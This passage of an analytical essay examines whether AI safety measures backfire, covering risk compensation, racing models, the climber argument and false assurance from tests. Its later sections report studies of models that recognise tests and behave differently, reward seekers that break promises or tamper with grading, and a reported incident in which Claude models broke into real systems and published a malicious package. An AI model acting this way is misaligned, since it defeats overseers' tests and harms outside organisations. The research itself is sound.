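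The models tested were small and chose between two written answers, so a larger model acting on its own might behave differently. Even if larger models show the same effect, it isn't a good reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI, because people need that information to prevent them. Adding positive documents worked much better than filtering, and it lowered average scores on ability tests by at most four percentage points. Developers can also keep documents such as test questions or logs of agents planning an attack out of the training data while leaving them available to people.

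### What to ask for before adopting a measure

The evidence a screener can reasonably demand depends on the measure. A developer can train small models on different texts and compare them, but nobody can rerun the founding of a company, so the screener has to examine the founders' claims about what would happen without the company.

| What could add to the danger | Evidence to request | Signs that the measure needs redesign |
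|---|---|---|
| A safety technique or a new company | Tests of the technique's effect on general abilities; a dated estimate of when others would do the same; binding limits on what the company will build | The safety benefit is small or would soon arrive anyway, while the gain in speed is large |
| Disclosure of capabilities | What rivals already know; how close they are; whether they will also see each other's precautions | It reveals a close race and nothing about safety |
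| A test of dangerous abilities | An outside attempt to break the isolation; proof that monitors are running; the name of someone who can stop the test at once | Staff have removed protections that the test would work with |
| A search for software flaws | Security of the unfixed list; share of reports that are false alarms; time from report to installed fix | Reports grow much faster than fixes |
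| Published accounts of AI misbehaviour | Comparisons of models trained with and without the text, after safety training and on situations the text does not cover | Bad behaviour persists even when developers add positive examples |

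## Do developers and users take more risk because of it?

Risk compensation can turn a real protection into a net harm. In the earlier example of an AI agent with a monitor, dangerous actions per task halved but the number of tasks tripled, so the total number of dangerous actions rose by half.

If a measure prevents a share r of the failures per use and use then grows k-fold, expected failures become k(1 − r) times what they were, so they rise if k is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − r). Doubling use cancels the benefit of a measure that prevents half of the failures per use. For a measure that prevents 90 per cent, it takes a tenfold increase, and for one that prevents 99 per cent, a hundredfold increase. A smaller increase is enough if each failure also does more damage, perhaps because the company now gives its agents access to customers' bank accounts. If the damage per failure doubles, a fivefold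 increase in use cancels the benefit of the 90 per cent measure.

Below the break-even point, extra use cancels only part of the protection, a share equal to (k − 1)(1 − r) ÷ r. If the monitor halves failures and the workload grows by half, failures fall to 75 per cent of their old level instead of 50 per cent, so the extra work cancels half the benefit. The monitor is still worth having, and the calculation doesn't count any good the extra work does.

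### When developers spend safety on performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of companies competing to build a risky technology. Each company decides how much performance to aim for. Higher performance brings a bigger reward and a better chance of beating rivals, but it also makes a disaster more likely. When researchers discover a way to make systems safer, a company can build the same system with less risk. But extra performance now adds less risk, so the company has a reason to aim higher. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can lead companies to raise performance until the whole safety gain is gone.

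The exception is a company for which further performance improvements are prohibitively expensive. It can't trade the safety gain for more performance, so its risk falls.

In a simplified example, one company with no rivals earns one unit of money for each unit of performance, P, unless there is a disaster. Each unit of performance adds c to the probability of disaster, and a disaster costs the company its earnings plus a further loss, D. The company chooses P, up to a maximum of 100, to maximise P(1 − cP) − DcP. Safety research lowers c. The example is meant only to show the pattern, and its percentages are unrealistically high.

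| Risk added per unit of performance (c) | Company that ignores disasters | Company that fears only lost earnings (D = 0) | More careful company (D = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | performance 100, risk 100% | performance 50, risk 50% | performance 25, risk 25% |
| 0.5 points | performance 100, risk 50% | performance 100, risk 50% | performance 75, risk 37.5% |
| 0.25 points | performance 100, risk 25% | performance 100, risk 25% | performance 100, risk 25% |
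| 0.1 points | performance 100, risk 10% | performance 100, risk 10% | performance 100, risk 10% |

The first safety advance, from 1 point to 0.5, halves the risk from the company that ignores disasters, because that company was already at the performance ceiling. It leaves the risk from the second company unchanged and raises the risk from the most careful one, which responds by tripling its performance. Later advances reduce the risk from all three. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies are careless, and that only large ones are sure to help when companies are fairly careful.

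A net rise in risk is still the least likely outcome, less plausible than a partial or complete loss of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation notes that a net rise requires both a safety advance that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the competition, and calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the ceiling itself.

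Subsidies run into a similar problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what happens when somebody makes computing power cheaper for developers, who divide it between performance and safety. The equations are:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and Xp and Xs are the computing power used to improve each. A and B are constants, α and β describe how quickly extra computing power brings improvement, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, if α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that quadruples both Xp and Xs doubles its performance but halves its odds of avoiding a disaster. If those odds were 9 to 1, its risk of disaster rises from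 10 to about 18 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, while a large enough one brings the risk close to zero. A developer with a huge advantage can be careful without worrying about rivals. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduced safety. These results come from solving equations, not from observing companies, and the one about large subsidies assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on performance. A developer that could earn more by improving its system further might keep taking risks even without a close rival.

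Lower risk could also keep companies racing when a higher risk would have stopped them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggested that real people may respond less to the level of risk than the companies in the model do, so making the technology safer might not by itself make people more reckless.

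Weak rules may let one company leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak rules on the specialist alone can reduce safety, probably because the builder does less safety work if the law requires the specialist to make up the shortfall. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance.

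### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), three philosophers, take the worry much further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but not save her. Anyone who gives her the chalk ensures that she falls from higher up. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, on four premises:

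1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Common decency: if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

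If all four premises are true, people should not adopt AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments, because scalpels don't become more dangerous after they are sterilised.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also needs ever finer control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Even if AI helped to build the safeguards, its ability to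 do harm would sometimes exceed its ability to prevent it.

Those are good reasons to doubt that safety will always keep up, but they don't make failure certain. Also, the climber in the analogy keeps climbing until she falls, but people could stop making AI more powerful. Enforcing such a stop would be more like persuading her to come down than giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support restricting hardware or banning some kinds of AI research.

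Mitigation, which limits the damage once a failure happens, counts against the second premise, because with a safety net under the climber, a higher fall may do no more harm. Cappelen and colleagues have no objection to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals, unless it encourages faster AI development. However, they doubt that mitigation could cope with the worst disasters, and they warn that it might make the timing of failures more variable. If damage grows with the square of a system's power, a failure that is sure to happen at power 10 does 100 units of damage, while one that is equally likely to happen at power 5 or 15 does 125 on average, although the average power is the same.

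The second premise is also weaker if damage has a maximum. Once AI is powerful enough for a failure to kill everyone, more power can't kill more people, and a measure that postponed the failure would give everyone extra years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum would limit their argument but suggest that some fates might be worse than extinction.

Holists reply that later failures matter too. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The paper treats holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but the example is consistent with that premise and contradicts the one about things getting worse, because a worse first disaster comes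 with a better overall outcome.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later attacks will happen, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. AI that seemed safe could also attract money and bring the final disaster forward. Some other holists think AI's benefits could outweigh the risk, but the answer to them is that the harms are as speculative as the benefits. Others hope that people will learn from a serious first failure, and the answer to them is that each new climb raises the same problem. But people can learn from incidents far smaller than 10,000 deaths, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

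The premise of common decency is harder to dispute, although some philosophers would keep a promise even if they expected a worse result. The comparison is the premise that best distinguishes between safety measures, because it fits a technique whose main effect is to let a company release a more powerful model, but not a hospital's paper forms or a legal limit on what a model may do. A screener can therefore use the argument to pick out measures that need a closer look, but not to reject safety work in general.

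### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, makes the narrower argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving obvious safety problems brings a system's release forward and leaves less time to solve hidden ones. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a release until obvious problems are solved, such as models helping terrorists build biological weapons, but they may allow one while problems that are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot remain unsolved.

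Suppose a visible problem would delay a system's release for eight years, which gives researchers time to solve a hidden problem that takes six. If extra effort solves the visible problem in three years, the company releases the system three years before anyone has solved the hidden one. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or may even make one more likely, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

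Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of a visible problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the developer xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies would release their systems anyway, fixing visible problems makes those systems safer without speeding up their release. Dai replied that the argument then applies only to problems that would delay a release. The argument still holds for those problems, but the reply weakens the proposed remedy, because making a hidden problem visible achieves little if leaders ignore visible ones.

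Working on visible problems can also help with solving hidden ones later, which was part of Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that many hidden problems may be neglected because they are unimportant. Dai declined to give examples of hidden problems in the original post, saying that most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them. That makes the argument hard to test, although Dai later published a list.

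To use Dai's argument, a screener only needs to ask whether the visible problem is what is keeping a system from being released, and what else would remain unsolved if that problem went away. The screener doesn't have to know what the hidden problems are.

### Releases that cite better safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 is a clear case of a developer widening access because its safeguards had improved. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this class of model too dangerous for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had said wider access would depend on sufficient safeguards. In June Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release"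 and launched Fable 5.

The main safeguard is a set of filters that detect requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also reports that testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the filters. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards finding one in a short test.

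This case supports Dai's assumption that a visible danger can delay a release, though only by about two months. It doesn't show that the safeguards increased overall risk. When a model goes from a small group of vetted defenders to everyone, more misuse might get through than before, even with a filter that stops nearly all of it. But public access also has benefits, and Anthropic had said in advance that it hoped to widen access. The safeguards alone may not have decided the date, since Fortune notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public.

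In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). OpenAI planned to give the chatbot more personality and eventually allow erotica for verified adults. Axios adds that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, so the safety work may have allowed the decision rather than motivated it.

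It is harder to tell whether users rely more on AI because it has become safer. New models usually become safer and more useful at the same time, and people would use a more useful model more anyway. Research on cars offers some evidence about how people respond to automated help. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, analysed records for 2.6 million cars in Israel. Systems that warn drivers about leaving their lane, getting too close to the car in front or approaching a pedestrian were associated with about 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets. The association held only among drivers prone to other violations, judged by their parking tickets. The study compares car models, so it can't show that anyone sped up after getting a warning system. But it is a reason to look at the least careful AI users separately, because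 an average across all users may hide an effect on them.

### Seat belts, masks and helmets

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars would take more risks, and concluded that American safety standards had achieved little. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept of risk compensation, reports that later research proved his results wrong. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved fewer lives than the government estimated, but found no significant support for risk compensation.

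*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that study to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most estimates showed no increase in those deaths. Some estimates that gave more weight to populous states did show an increase where a state had tightened a weaker law, so drivers there may have taken somewhat more risk.

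Masks produced clearer changes in behaviour. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), experimenters asked for directions in more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The researchers found that even if a mask only halved the risk of infection and people came 15 centimetres closer, wearing one would still reduce the risk overall.

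People could also change behaviours other than the distance they kept. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data to find that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. The researchers could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result. A screener who checks only one behaviour could likewise miss the one that matters, for example by counting an AI agent's tasks but not the systems it can reach.

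Laboratory results can overstate the danger. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, found that people took more risks in a laboratory task when their eye-tracking equipment was mounted on a helmet instead of a baseball cap. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concluded that the protection cyclists get from helmets probably outweighs any change in their behaviour.

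Risk compensation does more harm when it spreads beyond the people protected. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV, and *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reports models in which people then take more sexual risks. In these models, the programme loses little of its benefit to the population if only circumcised men and their partners take more risks, but much more if all adults do. Similarly, one developer's good safeguards could do harm if they led regulators to worry less about developers without them.

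Most of this research suggests that compensation occurs in some settings but usually offsets only part of the safety benefit. AI companies may compensate more than drivers do. A reckless driver may die in the crash, while much of the harm from an AI disaster falls on people outside the company. A cautious company may also lose business to a rival, a pressure that drivers seldom face. Driving is limited by the hours people have, but a company can run a hundred times as many AI agents within months. That would bring the number of failures back to its original level even if a safety measure prevented 99 per cent of them.

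### Tying a safety gain to a limit on use

Before a measure takes effect, a screener should record how much people use the system, what it has access to and how often humans check its work. Comparing these figures with the same ones some months later will show whether people are taking more risk. Changes in plans can give an earlier warning, such as when a developer chooses an earlier release date after a good safety result or budgets for fewer human reviewers. None of these changes proves that risk has risen, but the screener can include them in the break-even calculation.

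A company or regulator can also decide in advance what share, f, of a safety gain may go towards extra use. If the safety measure prevents a share r of failures, use may grow to 1 + f × r ÷ (1 − r) times its old level. For a monitor that prevents 90 per cent of failures, a limit of one half would allow 5.5 times as much use and still cut expected failures by 45 per cent. The limit should depend on a cautious estimate of r, because a monitored system that gets through 300 test tasks without a failure could still fail about once in every 100 tasks.

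A limit on use works best for failures that happen often enough to be counted. For rarer and more serious ones, a limit on capability or access may work better, because it acts like the performance ceiling in Trager and colleagues' model. In the table above, if a regulator had capped the most careful company's performance at 25, the first safety advance would have halved the company's risk to 12.5 per cent instead of raising it to 37.5 per cent.

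Dai's problem calls for a limit on timing, such as an earliest release date that a developer commits to keep even if it solves the visible problems early. Researchers would then have the remaining time to look for other problems. The commitment would do little if the developer could drop it when a rival moves ahead, so someone outside the company should have to approve any change.

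## Does the measure make AI seem safer than it is?

A safety test changes what people believe about a model without itself making the model safer. When a model passes, the developer may release it, a hospital may stop checking its output, and a regulator may move on to another company. If the test missed a danger, all three have dropped precautions they still needed. Audits and labels can mislead people in the same way, and a label often reaches customers who don't know what the assessor checked.

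### How much risk remains after a pass

Suppose 10 per cent of the models a developer builds are dangerous, in that they would break into other people's computers to finish a task. The developer's test wrongly passes 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 20 of the 830 models that pass, or 2.4 per cent, are dangerous.

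Bayes' theorem gives the answer for any starting figures:

chance of danger after a pass = pm ÷ [pm + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Here p is the chance that the model was dangerous before the test, m is the miss rate, and a is the share of safe models that fail. The pass in the example is good evidence, since it cuts the chance of danger by about three-quarters. But if half of the developer's models were dangerous, the same pass would leave an 18 per cent chance that this one is. People who started with very different estimates will therefore still disagree after a pass.

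These figures depend on the miss rate being known and constant. The table shows what happens if some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test and behave well | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.4% |
| Half | 60 | 6.9% |
| Nine in ten | 92 | 10.2% |
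| All | 100 | 11.0% |

In the bottom two rows, a model that passes is slightly more likely to be dangerous than one that hasn't been tested, because the test passes almost every dangerous model and rejects some of the safe ones.

Whether the test does harm depends on what the developer does next. Suppose that without a test, the developer would let only its own staff use the models, and that each dangerous model would then cause one unit of damage. The 100 dangerous models among the 1,000 would cause 100 units. With the test, the developer shelves the models that fail and opens the rest to three times as many people, which triples the damage from each dangerous model. If the miss rate really is 20 per cent, 20 dangerous models pass and the total falls to 60 units (20 × 3). If half of the dangerous models recognise the test, 60 pass and the total rises to 180 units (60 × 3), while the developer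 still believes it is 60. If the developer had still let only its own staff use the models, even this poor test would have cut the damage from 100 units to 60.

### When models recognise a test

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent tasks came from a test or from real use. There were 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model considers whether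 it is being tested without being prompted, or how often it changes its behaviour as a result.

Other developers' models show the same awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Meta's Muse Spark named the organisations that run such tests in its written reasoning, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

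Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated tasks, and a second model judges whether this awareness shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the test results.

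Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested come closer to an answer. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing its thoughts about being in a test made it act covertly more often, and inserting such thoughts had the opposite effect, though both effects were clear but partial. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls this work tentative, as it took a couple of days and used a single task.

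Results from OpenAI suggest the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test was for.

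When a model behaves better in tests than in use, the miss rate rises, which produces false assurance. A model that behaves worse in tests, perhaps because it treats nothing in them as real, causes more false alarms. These waste time and may delay a useful model, but they don't make anyone less careful. Because the effect can go either way, assessors can't apply a standard correction and have to compare each model's behaviour in tests and in use, as OpenAI has started to do.

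Some assessors have declined to rely on results they didn't trust. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who refused to issue an assessment for the same reason. These decisions give the public less information but also reduce false assurance.

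### Models that do what the grader wants

During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by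 breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. So the late version would look very honest in a test it believed rewarded honesty, but might break most of its promises wherever it believed only results counted. OpenAI never released these unfinished versions, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Developers also give their finished models safety training, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual methods will remove the problem, because there is nothing for training to correct when a model correctly guesses what the grader rewards.

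In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a misaligned model by training one of Anthropic's models on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. The model attacked outside computer systems and tampered with its own grading in simulations with a score to win, but it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. The researchers conclude that its misalignment would have been very hard to spot with normal behavioural tests.

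In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving safety training based on ordinary chat prompts to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks, where it used tools on its own. An assessor who tested only conversations would have passed it. Training can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

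### A reassuring assessment of Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, and reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". Six days later, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth case. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because a testing partner had set up the environments wrongly.

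In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

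The checks did find part of the problem. The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5 had reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals, and that it often recognised tests without mentioning it. But the assessors underestimated how far this recklessness could go. Nobody had tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, and the trouble occurred in exercises of this kind.

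The test scores also influenced how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. It had made two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake. This is a good example of false assurance, because the staff treated a difference too small for their tests to measure as unimportant. But usability would have favoured that version anyway, and the attacks would not have happened if the partner had isolated the environments.

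Anthropic has since recreated the situation and run each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run the model correctly identified something about the situation as fake, so these rates may overstate how often the models would act this way in real use. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low.

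### Benchmarks that rise with ability

An earlier worry was that safety scores might measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models, and found that many of the safety scores closely tracked this ability and the computing power used in training. If a benchmark consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, for example, a larger model gets more of them right because it has learned more facts, even if its developer did no work on safety. The developer can then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

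The improvement may still be real, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for many purposes. But a screener can't use that improvement to judge dangers that grow with ability, such as skill at cyberattacks. The paper recommended measuring safety with goals that researchers can separate from general ability.

Developers now also rely on long simulated tasks in which a model can do something harmful. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that better models tend to be better at recognising these simulations. Greater ability may therefore make the score less trustworthy, which adds to the concern in 2024 that ability raised the score directly.

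A model's test results can also depend on its scaffold, the instructions and software around it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 180 transcripts from three leading models with different scaffolds. The same scaffold raised one model's support for checking its answers to the maximum and left another's unchanged. The researchers argue that claims about safety should specify whether the evidence comes from a model's isolated answers, from conversations with users or from real deployment. A hospital that relies on a score from isolated answers has to guess how safe the model will be in conversations and in real deployment.

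### Auditors, wording and promises

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company can hire somebody else next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered.

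AI auditors face the same temptation, and their work is harder to recheck. An engineer can check a chimney again with another instrument, but an AI company controls access to the model, the records and often the test itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that outsiders can't use. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some matters.

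Vague wording makes a reassuring claim hard to disprove. If a company describes a risk as "very low" without a number or a definition, nobody can say afterwards whether it was wrong. A customer may also take "very low" to mean one in a million when an employee who worked on the assessment would have said one in a hundred.

Voluntary commitments can also cover less than they appear to. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, which 15 companies eventually signed. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could release a model that only matched its rivals' best without the commitments applying, and the phrase "overall more powerful" was open to dispute. The version for companies that joined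 in September instead compared a new model with the company's own best model, a condition that was harder to avoid.

The study scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored especially low on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17 per cent. A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published nothing, and security teams have good reasons to keep some details private. The public can't tell which is the case, so a signature alone shouldn't reassure them.

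### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

A failed test can be informative even if a pass would tell us little. In the example above, 170 of the 1,000 models fail and 80 of those are dangerous, so a failure raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 47 per cent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and pass it, 130 models fail and 40 of them are dangerous, so a failure still raises the chance to 31 per cent. A developer can reasonably stop a release because a model failed the test, even though it would be foolish to treat a pass as proof of safety.

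Tests also leave records that people can search later. Without them, Anthropic might never have known about the break-ins. It found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Gathering material for an outside investigation that METR had agreed to conduct helped Anthropic discover that it had missed some transcripts, including one that showed the fourth break-in. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

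A bad result can prompt action too. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved, and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use. This is the company's own account, but it is encouraging because the tests were based on real failures and resembled the work the model would do.

Dropping imperfect tests would also do little to make developers cautious. Most would still release their models, relying instead on staff impressions and customer feedback. The realistic alternative to an imperfect test is usually a better test, or the same test with more modest claims about what it shows.

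### When a pass should count

A pass deserves weight only if the assessor can say how often the test misses dangerous models. Assessors can estimate this miss rate by running the test on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, like the one Qi and colleagues trained, without being told which they are. If the test catches all of 20 such models, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It could be higher for models that became dangerous in other ways, since researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

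The assessor should also state what the pass covers, including the version of the model, the tools it had and how long its tasks lasted. The runs in which Claude models attacked real systems took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a pass on ten-minute tasks would have been poor evidence of how the models would behave in those runs. If the developer changes the model or gives it new tools, the pass should lapse until somebody repeats the relevant tests.

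For an outside assessor to be independent, the company should not be able to switch to a more lenient one after a bad result, withhold payment or block publication. A regulator or a common fund could assign and pay assessors, as in Gujarat. Until such a system exists, companies can at least publish the outside review alongside their own conclusions. In October 2025, Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low but not negligible.

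An independent assessor who sees only the transcripts that a company selects can check the company's interpretation of them, but not whether it left out the worst ones. METR's agreement to investigate the Claude break-ins covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

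Finally, the developer should commit in advance to what it will do if the model passes, fails or gets an inconclusive result. After a failure, it might keep the model from the public until an outside assessor has tested a repaired version. After a pass, it might widen access by a set amount. The result should count as inconclusive if the model appears to have recognised the test and nobody can show how that affected its behaviour. In the example above, the chance of danger would still be 10 per cent, and only the developer's own staff should keep using the model.

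## Does the measure move risky development elsewhere?

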